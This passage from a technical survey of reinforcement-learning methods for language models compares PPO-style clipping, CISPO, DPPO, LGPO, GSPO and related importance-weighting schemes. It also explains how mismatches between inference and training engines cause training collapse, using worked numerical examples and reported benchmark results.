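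With an advantage of −1, clipping takes effect at low ratios instead of high ones. At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum of −0.7 and −0.8 is the constant −0.8, so the gradient is zero and training stops pushing down a token that has already become much less likely. At 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped −1.3, so training continues to push the token down.

### Clipping does not bound the KL divergence

Clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside the range, as Schulman and colleagues put it, but it does not keep the ratio inside. The first update on a batch starts with every ratio at 1, where clipping has no effect, so a large step can go past the limit. Suppose the model in the running example samples B, with an advantage of 0.7, and takes a step of size 5. Its probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.02, 0.96, 0.02). B's ratio is then 4.8 and KL(start ‖ new) is 2.4. The clipped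 objective has no gradient there, so it does not reverse the step, whereas a KL penalty would pull the model back.

Smaller steps can also cross the limit, because all tokens share the same weights. Updates for other tokens can keep changing a token's probability after its own gradient has become zero. Clipping applies only to the tokens in the batch. If the batch contains only B and B's ratio is 1.2, C's probability can still fall from 0.1 to 0.001. The KL divergence is then 0.37, and it grows without bound as C's probability approaches zero.

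Clipping worked well in the original tests, which used seven simulated robot tasks with three runs on each. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the update, the average score was −0.39, because one task ended far below the random policy. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed KL penalty and 0.74 for the best adaptive one, which doubled or halved its strength to keep the divergence near a target. The width of the clipping range mattered about as much as the choice of method, since clipping at 0.3 scored only 0.70. These policies were networks with two layers of 64 units that controlled a robot's joints, so the scores are weak evidence about models that choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

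### One range for rare and common tokens

With a range of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the edge of the range after a change of 0.002, while a token at 0.8 reaches it only after a change of 0.16. A token that starts above about 0.83 cannot reach the upper edge, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

The next table adds two example changes from Qi and colleagues. In the KL column, all the other tokens count as a single alternative.

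| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Outside the 20% range? | KL(old ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 1.2 | at the edge | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | at the edge | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | yes | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | no | 0.18 |

Clipping stops the third change and allows the fourth, although the fourth has about 19 times the KL divergence. This happens because total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might have chosen, while clipping uses |ratio − 1| only for the token that policy did choose, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

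Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO to check whether clipping slows learning. Most of the tokens whose gradient clipping removed had probabilities below about 0.15, and many came where the model was uncertain what to write next. When the researchers switched clipping off for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster.

### A wider upper range and CISPO

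*DAPO* keeps the clipping rule but sets separate lower and upper limits, usually 0.2 and 0.28, so a token can lose 20% of its probability or gain 28% before the gradient disappears. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), the higher upper limit is meant to let training raise the probability of rare tokens that help the model explore. The change is small in absolute terms, since a token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. Raising the upper limit came with a gain of 2 points in DAPO's sequence of experiments.

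Qi and colleagues found that the lower limit may matter more. They tested removing the limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the reward later fell as the model's output lost variety. Removing only the upper limit kept the output varied but hardly sped up learning, and removing both limits worked best.

The Chinese company MiniMax took a different approach with CISPO, which it introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its developers had noticed that clipping dropped tokens whose ratios rose sharply during an update. CISPO keeps every token and caps the ratio only where it serves as a weight. The token's gradient is

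min(ratio, cap) × advantage × ∇ log π(token),

and the code treats the capped ratio as a constant. With a cap of 1.28, for example, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 3 keeps a weight of 1.28, where PPO would give it no gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance and a gradient from every token.

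*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still used CISPO, with an upper cap on a token's weight and no lower limit above zero. When a token has a negative advantage, its weight therefore shrinks as the model makes it less likely, much as the weight of wrong answers does in TOPR. According to the report, the upper cap prevents excessively large updates. The cap limits how strongly one token counts in one update, but not how far the model moves over several, because a token with a positive advantage still gets pushed up when its ratio is 3 or 30.

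Evidence conflicts on whether this is a problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance of the recent methods tested. Qi and colleagues saw CISPO collapse both in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and in a larger run with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. CISPO can evidently train large models well, but its stability seems to depend on the rest of the training system.

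### Limiting the divergence directly

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on the divergence between the old and new next-token distributions. A token loses its gradient if this divergence already exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. Computing the full divergence would require storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so the simplest version of DPPO uses only the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, this version would allow the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 and stop the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, whereas PPO's clipping does the reverse. A version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

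To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 MATH problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close, but importance weighting with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent this collapse. They found that they only needed to ignore tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen by more than 0.5. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of the updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They suggest that heavy penalties on tokens the model considers likely damage what it already knows.

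The choice of which old probabilities to measure from also matters. Most systems generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program. When DPPO measured its distance from those recomputed values, training collapsed, so Qi and colleagues recommend using the values recorded during generation. Skipping the recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training computation.

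In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than CISPO and than GRPO with DAPO's wider range. It also beat GRPO in two tests with a reward model. These comparisons come from the method's designers. Like PPO, DPPO removes gradients, so it cannot undo a step that has already gone too far. If the new next-token distribution is too far from the old one in KL divergence, *TROLL* (2025) replaces it with the closest distribution that satisfies the limit.

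### Removing the ratio's two roles one at a time

In PPO and GRPO, the ratio multiplies a token's gradient and also determines whether clipping removes it. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects to the first role because, among tokens with positive advantages, the more a token's probability has already risen, the larger its weight. A token with a ratio of 1.2 counts twice as much as one with a ratio of 0.6. However, the exact policy gradient also favours whatever the model now produces most often, as it did with B and C in the running example, so the objection is to how the policy gradient itself weights tokens, not to an error in the correction.

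In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both roles. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch had 128 prompts with 8 answers each, and they updated the model twice per batch for 300 steps. Setting the weight to 1 while keeping the clipping rule barely affected stability and made learning only slightly worse. Keeping the weight but removing clipping made training unstable. Removing the weight was also harmless in DAPO and in GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of tokens.

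Dr. GRPO, by contrast, reached a final reward of 0.74 with both the weight and clipping, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from GRPO to the size of the updates, which are smaller in Dr. GRPO because it does not divide by the standard deviation. Larger updates would need a stricter limit. Running GRPO without clipping but with a lower learning rate would test this explanation. The Dr. GRPO runs lasted only 300 steps, so they do not rule out a later collapse.

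Two updates per batch is also a weak test of the weight, because the ratios have little time to move away from 1. Zhang and colleagues expect the weight to matter more when the answers are older.

### One update per batch

If the training program updates the model only once before sampling new answers, the old and new probabilities it computes are equal, so their ratio is always 1 and clipping never removes anything. The ratio would differ slightly from 1 if the program used the probabilities recorded during generation as the old ones, as Qi and colleagues recommend.

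When Zhang and colleagues trained this way, GRPO improved at first, then drifted far from the starting model and collapsed within 800 steps. A small penalty for distance from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent this, and the reward fell to zero at around step 900. GRPO also deteriorated late in training with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems. On-policy training can therefore still collapse, because using fresh answers removes the need for a correction but does not limit the size of a step. Chaudhry's GRPO runs, however, also made one update per batch and improved over 300 steps.

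### Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization

Zhang and colleagues' proposed replacement, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), uses no ratio. For each answer, it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens under the current policy. If the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86, LGPO ignores the whole answer. It trains on all other answers with the plain policy gradient.

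The motivation is a formula for the smallest KL divergence that results from changing one outcome's probability p by a small amount d:

KL ≈ d² / (2p(1 − p)).

For the same d, the result is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The formula is symmetric, so very rare tokens are also sensitive. But answers with a low average probability seldom appear, and ignoring them as well did not help.

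The formula assumes that training changes every probability by the same amount, but ordinary gradient steps do not. If a step changes a token's logit by a fixed amount, a near-certain probability barely changes, and the KL divergence is largest at p = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues reply that their optimiser, Adam, rescales small gradients, so the probabilities of near-certain tokens can still change. This is plausible, but it means their argument depends more on the experiments than on the formula.

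LGPO stayed stable with both one and 16 updates per batch. GRPO collapsed with one update, and with 16 it ended with a reward of 0.66, compared with 0.76 for LGPO. In the mathematics tests, which used four updates per batch, the two methods' average benchmark scores were close. With the 3-billion-parameter model, LGPO scored 26.0% and GRPO 25.5%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, LGPO scored 34.0% and GRPO 33.0%.

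One pass through the data took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, a reduction of about 15%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an 18% reduction in training time, but 18% is the increase in speed. LGPO saves time by not recomputing the old probabilities, so the saving would be smaller compared with a system that reuses the recorded ones.

Further tests support the choice of which answers to ignore. Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Ignoring only the high-probability answers with positive advantages also led to collapse, although Zhang and colleagues do not say how quickly. On Countdown, LGPO ignored 24.7% of the training tokens. About half of these had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing, 45% had negative advantages and only 6% positive ones. The main effect was therefore to stop penalising wrong answers that the model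 had written with high confidence. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a few large reductions in the probability of likely tokens caused the collapse in their test.

The gate does not measure distance from the sampling policy, although Zhang and colleagues call it a trust region. An answer still contributes when its typical token probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.85, a ratio of 2.8. Loosening the threshold led to early collapse, and tightening it lowered rewards. All the experiments used models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters on tasks that a program can check, and most of the tests that isolate a cause used Countdown alone. It remains unknown whether the gate works for much larger models or with learned reward models.

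## Should old samples be reweighted by token or by sequence?

PPO and GRPO multiply the gradient of each token in an old answer by that token's own importance ratio. The exact correction uses one ratio for the whole answer, but on long answers this ratio varies too much to be useful. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a compromise called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), and researchers have since suggested several others.

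### The exact correction is a product

REINFORCE averages r(y) × ∇ log π(y) over answers from the current policy π. If the answers come from a sampling policy μ, multiplying each one by π(y)/μ(y) restores the right average:

Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × r(y) × ∇ log π(y) = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y) = ∇J.

This works as long as μ gives some probability to every answer that π can produce. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so its ratio is too:

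π(y)/μ(y) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ, where ρₜ is the importance ratio of token t.

Suppose again that training has moved the running example from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The probability of the first token, which B and C share, has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, a ratio of 2. The probability of B's second token has risen from 2/3 to 5/6, a ratio of 1.25, and that of C's has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the token ratios gives 2.5 for B and 1 for C, the same as the ratios of the whole answers' probabilities.

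In a long answer, the product of the token ratios can be extreme even when each ratio is close to 1. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.001 per token gives a product of 2.7, a ratio of 1.01 gives about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004.

Real answers have some token ratios above 1 and some below. Their product still averages 1 over the sampling policy's answers, but its spread grows quickly with length. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the token ratios are independent and each has variance δ, the product over H tokens has variance (1 + δ)ᴴ − 1. When a token's ratio typically differs from 1 by 0.1, δ is 0.01, and the variance at 1,000 tokens is again about 21,000. If the logarithm of the product is roughly normal, a typical answer has a weight of about 0.007, and a few answers with very large weights bring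 the average up to 1.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) points out that those few answers dominate the gradient estimate. A common formula for a batch's effective size divides the number of answers by 1 plus the variance of the weights. By that formula, 21,000 of these old answers count as about one fresh answer.

Capping the product reduces variance but adds bias. A constant added to every reward also no longer cancels out. Suppose a cap of 2 lowers B's weight from 2.5 to 2. If every answer earned a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, but the average estimate would still push B's logit down by 0.05 and A's up by 0.04. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's mean reward solves this problem for whole-answer ratios. With clipped token ratios, a bias generally remains unless the code also subtracts the average weighted gradient over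 the vocabulary at each position.

### What a token's own ratio misses

Weighting each token t by its own ratio ρₜ avoids multiplying ratios across tokens. However, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that token ratios correct only the choice of the next token after each stored history (the prompt and the tokens so far), and the histories themselves still come from the sampling policy.

Suppose only B is correct. The model now reaches the choice between B and C 60% of the time instead of 30%, so that choice should count twice as much as before. The exact gradient for the logit of B's second token is 0.6 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.083. Token ratios give 0.3 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.042, which is half as much.

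Han and Hu show that token ratios give an unbiased estimate of a different gradient, that of the surrogate objective used by TRPO and PPO. The bound on the surrogate's error in *FlashREINFORCE* grows with the square of the answer's length for a given change per token, as does the bound of Qi and colleagues.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) keeps token ratios, but only for tokens that fail a rejection-sampling test. Tokens that pass count as on-policy and get a weight of 1.

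### GSPO's argument and its gradient

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that token ratios are a misuse of importance sampling. The technique relies on averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token from each next-token distribution, so they expect its ratios to add noise that builds up over long answers. They also argue that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", which means the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does.

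The point about single samples is weak, because the averaging can take place across all the answers in a batch. Han and Hu's result for the surrogate doesn't require several samples at each position. The principle about units has more support, since the exact correction does apply to the whole answer. GSPO, however, does not use the exact correction. To keep the ratio manageable, it takes the nth root for an answer of n tokens:

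s(y) = (π(y)/μ(y))^(1/n).

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the running example it is √2.5 ≈ 1.58 for B and 1 for C.

GSPO multiplies s(y) by the same advantage as GRPO and applies PPO's clipping rule to whole answers, so an answer either keeps the gradient of all its tokens or loses it. For an unclipped answer with advantage A, the gradients are

GSPO: A × s(y) × (1/n) × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ)

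GRPO: A × (1/n) × Σ ρₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ).

GSPO gives every token in the answer the same weight, while GRPO gives each token its own. On the first mini-batch after sampling, the current policy is still the sampling policy, so every ρₜ and s(y) equals 1. Both formulas then reduce to A × (1/n) × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ), so the two methods make the same first update and can differ only afterwards.

### What a limit of 1.0004 allows

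Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's range to 0.9997–1.0004 and GRPO's to 0.8–1.27. GSPO's range applies to the average change per token, so it allows larger changes in the probability of the whole answer. The following table converts GSPO's range into limits on the whole answer's probability ratio.

| Answer length | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.74 | 1.49 |
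| 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 55 |

A good answer of 10,000 tokens can thus become about 55 times as likely before GSPO stops reinforcing it, while one of 100 tokens can become only 4% more likely.

Within the range, s(y) is so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes the gradient by at most 0.04%. GSPO therefore hardly reweights these answers, and its main effect is to leave some answers out. This fits the finding of Zhang, Kim and colleagues, described in the previous section, that replacing GSPO's weight with 1 did no harm.

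### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The team split each batch of answers into four mini-batches, so three of every four updates were off-policy. With the same computation and number of questions, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and did better on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's choice of experts, to train normally.

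After one update, about 10% of the experts that the model activated for the same answer had changed. Zheng and colleagues argue that these changes make individual token probabilities jump but affect the probability of the whole answer much less. This is a plausible reason why an average over the answer would be more stable.

GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which Zheng and colleagues take as further evidence that GRPO's token gradients are noisy. GSPO may instead have learned faster because leaving out whole answers whose probabilities have drifted keeps the policy from moving too far. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because GSPO changes the weight, the unit of clipping and the width of the clipping range together.

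### The team's revision in December 2025

Five months later, some of the same researchers published a defence of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as 1 + δₜ, where δₜ is small. Multiplying out the exact ratio gives

(1 + δ₁) × (1 + δ₂) × … × (1 + δₙ) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ,

if we ignore products of two or more δs. Using this sum in place of the exact ratio turns the objective into the average of r(y) × Σ ρₜ, apart from terms that do not affect the gradient. Its gradient is the average of r(y) × Σ ρₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ), which is REINFORCE with token ratios. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one.

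How good the approximation is depends on the size of the changes and the length of the answer. The values below are for 1,000 tokens with equal ratios.

| Ratio of each token | Exact product | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |

According to the December paper, token ratios are a good approximation only if the generation and training programs compute nearly the same probabilities and the model has changed little since it wrote the answers.

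The approximation also does not divide by answer length. Dividing by length, as GRPO does, means the result no longer approximates ∇J. In on-policy tests, adding this division lowered benchmark scores, although training remained stable.

This in effect reverses the main claim of the July paper, in which Zheng and colleagues called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" and blamed its token ratios. In the December analysis, token ratios are a necessary part of a valid objective, and problems arise when the two policies drift too far apart. The December paper criticises GRPO and CISPO for dividing by length but does not test GSPO. The same algebra applies to GSPO, however, because s(y) is approximately 1 + (1/n) × Σ δₜ. GSPO's gradient is therefore approximately the correct gradient with each answer's contribution divided by its length.

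Part of the July argument still holds. The exact correction applies to the whole answer, and token ratios approximate it poorly when answers are long and the policy has changed a lot, as can happen when the choice of experts changes. The GSPO experiments are also still evidence that the complete method can train a mixture-of-experts model stably without Routing Replay. It is still unclear whether clipping whole answers is better than clipping tokens. The December paper leaves that question to future work because clipping tokens had worked well enough.

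### Prefix ratios

Some methods from 2026 correct token t using only the ratios of tokens up to and including t. The ratios of later tokens multiply to 1 on average, whatever came before, so including them adds noise without improving the correction for token t. In Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), Zhang and colleagues weight token t by the prefix ratio ρ₁ × … × ρₜ. If only B is correct in the running example, B's second token gets the full weight of 2.5, which gives the right gradient of 0.083.

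The proof that this is unbiased assumes that each token has its own advantage, which does not depend on later tokens. In the experiments, every token shares the advantage of the whole answer, which does depend on later tokens, so the correction is incomplete. If only B is correct, the exact gradient for the logit of the shared first token is 0.20, but CTPO's weight of 2 gives 0.16. This estimate uses the old model's 2/3 chance of completing B after the shared token, although the chance is now 5/6.

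Prefix ratios vary more widely later in the answer, so a fixed clipping range mostly removes late tokens. CTPO therefore makes the range wider at later tokens, with its width on a logarithmic scale proportional to the square root of the token's position. The range is 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token and 0.45 to 4.9 at token 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to solve mathematics problems with Python. The smaller model averaged 51.4% across four competition benchmarks with CTPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 43.2% with GRPO. The larger model averaged 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6% respectively. With a fixed clipping range, CTPO averaged 55.7% on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO. The wider range for later tokens therefore seems to matter more than the prefix ratio alone, though most of the wider range's benefit came from AIME 2025.

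MinPRO, the method in Lei, Cheng and Tao's *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio of any earlier token in the answer, instead of by the product of all the earlier ratios. A token that has become unlikely thus reduces the weight of every token after it, and a long run of ratios slightly above 1 can't make the weight grow very large. But the smallest ratio never rises as the answer continues, so late tokens tend to count for less even if the full product is close to 1.

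Lei and colleagues deliberately trained on old samples, written 32 to 47 updates earlier. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 59.4% with MinPRO, 56.8% with CISPO, 50.0% with GSPO and 46.4% with GRPO. The comparison with CISPO is the most informative, because MinPRO uses the same caps and adds only the smallest ratio among earlier tokens. This raised the average by 2.6 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.9 points on Qwen3-14B-Base. Most of MinPRO's lead over GRPO therefore comes from something else, probably from capping weights instead of removing gradients, as CISPO does.

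On samples 64 to 79 updates old, replacing MinPRO's weight with the full prefix product lowered the average from 58.3% to 52.7%. CTPO may succeed with the same product because its samples are fresher as well as because its clipping range is wider for later tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-4B, a fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped at most about 20% of tokens even late in the answer, so most of the products were not extreme.

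### Soft Sequence Policy Optimization

Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, keep GSPO's geometric mean but first pass each token ratio through a smooth function that limits extreme values. In the version that performed best, a token's gradient has two weights. All tokens in the answer share the geometric mean of the limited ratios, and each token also has its own weight of

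1 / (1 + (ln ρₜ / τ)²),

where the temperature τ sets how quickly the weight falls. This weight is 1 when the token's probability has not changed and falls gradually as the probability moves in either direction.

The table compares the methods on a three-token answer with token ratios of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2. It leaves out clipping and division by length, and uses τ = 0.5 for Soft Sequence Policy Optimization (SSPO).

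| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact whole-answer ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GRPO | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| GSPO | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CTPO | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| MinPRO | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| SSPO | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

SSPO gives token 2 less weight than token 3, although token 2's probability has risen more. Importance weighting would give token 2 more weight, so SSPO works more like a soft trust region than a correction for old samples.

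Glazyrina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the best of five SSPO versions scored 91.6%, compared with 88.8% for the best competing method, which clips token ratios before taking their geometric mean. SSPO also led by 66.6% to 65.0% on MATH-500 and by 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. The AIME difference is only two problems out of 30. The comparison did not include GSPO. It also provides little evidence about long answers, because answers were limited to 512 tokens.

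A second set of results covers larger models and does include GSPO. But the paper's limitations section describes these results as "a calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings", so the scores don't reliably show how the methods compare.

### Filtering the ratios along the answer

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization*, smooth the token ratios from left to right. They expect neighbouring tokens to have similar ratios, so they treat sudden jumps as noise. Their method, KPO, uses a Kalman filter to keep a running estimate of the log ratio, moving it part of the way towards each new token's value. The filtered ratio then replaces the token's own.

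With the settings that worked best, the step settles at about 0.001, so the estimate is roughly an average over the last 1,000 tokens. This makes KPO close to a moving-average version of GSPO, with the same clipping limits. Unlike GSPO, it can clip one part of an answer and keep training on another.

He and colleagues classified tokens by whether their probability had risen, fallen or stayed about the same. Neighbouring tokens fell into different classes 43% of the time before the ratios were filtered, and only 1% of the time afterwards. This confirms that the filter smooths the ratios, but not that the smoothed values are more accurate. Apart from numerical error, the original ratios are already exact for the tokens they describe.

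He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four mini-batches per batch. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% with KPO, 52.2% with GSPO and 49.5% with GRPO. They did not test other models. KPO's filter must also process tokens one at a time, which they say makes it hard to run in parallel.

### GRPO and GSPO in other researchers' tests

The CTPO, KPO and MinPRO papers all use both GRPO and GSPO as baselines, so their comparisons of the two come from researchers who were not promoting either. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

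| Source | Model and age of samples | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, up to 15 updates old | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, 32 to 47 updates old | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, 32 to 47 updates old | 51.6 | 60.4 |

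GSPO leads in all six rows. Because its weights stay close to 1, this lead is better evidence for clipping whole answers than for reweighting them. But in Lei and colleagues' tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, GSPO lost 9.2 points with older samples, while CISPO, which uses token ratios, lost only 1.9. With old samples, how a method treats extreme ratios seems to matter more than whether it computes the ratios by token or by sequence.

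## Why does training collapse, and what prevents it?

A training run can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose most of its reward, often permanently. Researchers have traced such collapses to numerical differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them, to samples from older versions of the model, to changes in which parts of the model process each token, and to a loss of variety in the model's answers. The reward curve can look the same in all these cases, so finding the cause requires other measurements.

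### Two programs, two probabilities

Most training systems generate answers with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they add up the same numbers in different orders, and with limited precision the order can change the result. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 that can be represented is about 1.0078. So 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds to 1.0078.

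In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the resulting mismatch. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. Such large gaps are rare. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in each batch, but the log-probabilities of a few extreme tokens differed by nearly 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

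A token's importance ratio therefore has two parts:

(current probability, training engine) / (old probability, inference engine) = engine factor × staleness factor.

The engine factor compares the two engines at the old weights, and the staleness factor compares the new and old weights within the training engine. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training engine gives it 0.45 at the same weights, and later updates raise the training engine's probability to 0.54. The engine factor is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, the staleness factor is 0.54/0.45 = 1.2, and their product is 1.08. The product is closer to 1 than either factor, so it can seem harmless even when both factors have moved further.

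*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested whether a mismatch between the inference and training engines can cause collapse by itself. It introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE and made one update per batch, so no samples came from outdated weights. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. Because the runs differed only in the inference engine, this is strong evidence that mismatch can destabilise training.

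### How a small mismatch biases the update

A baseline no longer cancels out on average when the samples come from an engine other than the training engine. Suppose the inference engine gives the three answers of the running example probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the training engine gives them (0.68, 0.21, 0.11). If every answer has an advantage of 1, no answer is better than another and the average gradient should be zero. Instead, the average gradient for the logits is the inference engine's probabilities minus the training engine's, (0.02, −0.01, −0.01), which pulls the training engine's probabilities towards the inference engine's. If every advantage is −1, the gradient changes sign and pushes them further apart.

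*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this unwanted term the drift. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove the drift, because the expected advantage changes partway through an answer and is positive on the way to a correct result but negative after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin's score centering removes the drift by subtracting, at each position, the average gradient under the inference engine's probabilities.

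### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues' remedy was to multiply each token's gradient by its engine factor, up to a cap C:

weight = min( old probability in training engine / old probability in inference engine, C ).

With a cap of C = 2, a token with a probability of 0.4 in training and 0.5 in inference gets a weight of 0.8. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 has a ratio of 20, which is capped at 2. The cap keeps a few tokens from dominating the update but leaves part of the bias in place. A stricter variant, masked importance sampling, gives a weight of zero to tokens or answers whose ratio exceeds the limit.

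Yao and colleagues' later workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the correction improved ordinary BF16 training and stabilised it even when the inference engine used much lower precision. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that such corrections sometimes only delayed collapse, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training instead. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the weight, like other token ratios, does not correct the probability of the preceding text.

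The VeXact experiments suggest that a second filter can help. In GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B, the mismatch-free engine kept the reward near 0.93. With vLLM, the reward eventually collapsed to near zero in the run that recomputed the old probabilities in the training engine, and fell to about 0.4 in the run that used vLLM's recorded probabilities. Using truncated importance sampling and also removing whole answers that had accumulated too much mismatch brought the reward close to that of the mismatch-free run. Without a mismatch-free run for comparison, setting the limits for these filters is largely trial and error.

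The estimated KL divergence between the old and current policies can fail as a warning sign. In the same experiments, it stayed almost flat during the first 700 steps of the run with recomputed probabilities, while the reward was already falling. Both policies came from the training engine, so the estimate left out the inference engine. A more direct check is the KL divergence between the two engines at the same weights, which often rises sharply around a collapse.

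### More precise numbers

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for removing the mismatch at its source. Truncated importance sampling corrects the gradient, but training still optimises the model as the training engine computes it, not as the inference engine computes it for users. The correction also needs an extra pass through the model to recompute the old probabilities.

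Their fix is to replace BF16 with FP16, an older format that also uses 16 bits but divides them differently.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range (exponent) | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision (mantissa) | 7 | 10 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 66,000 |

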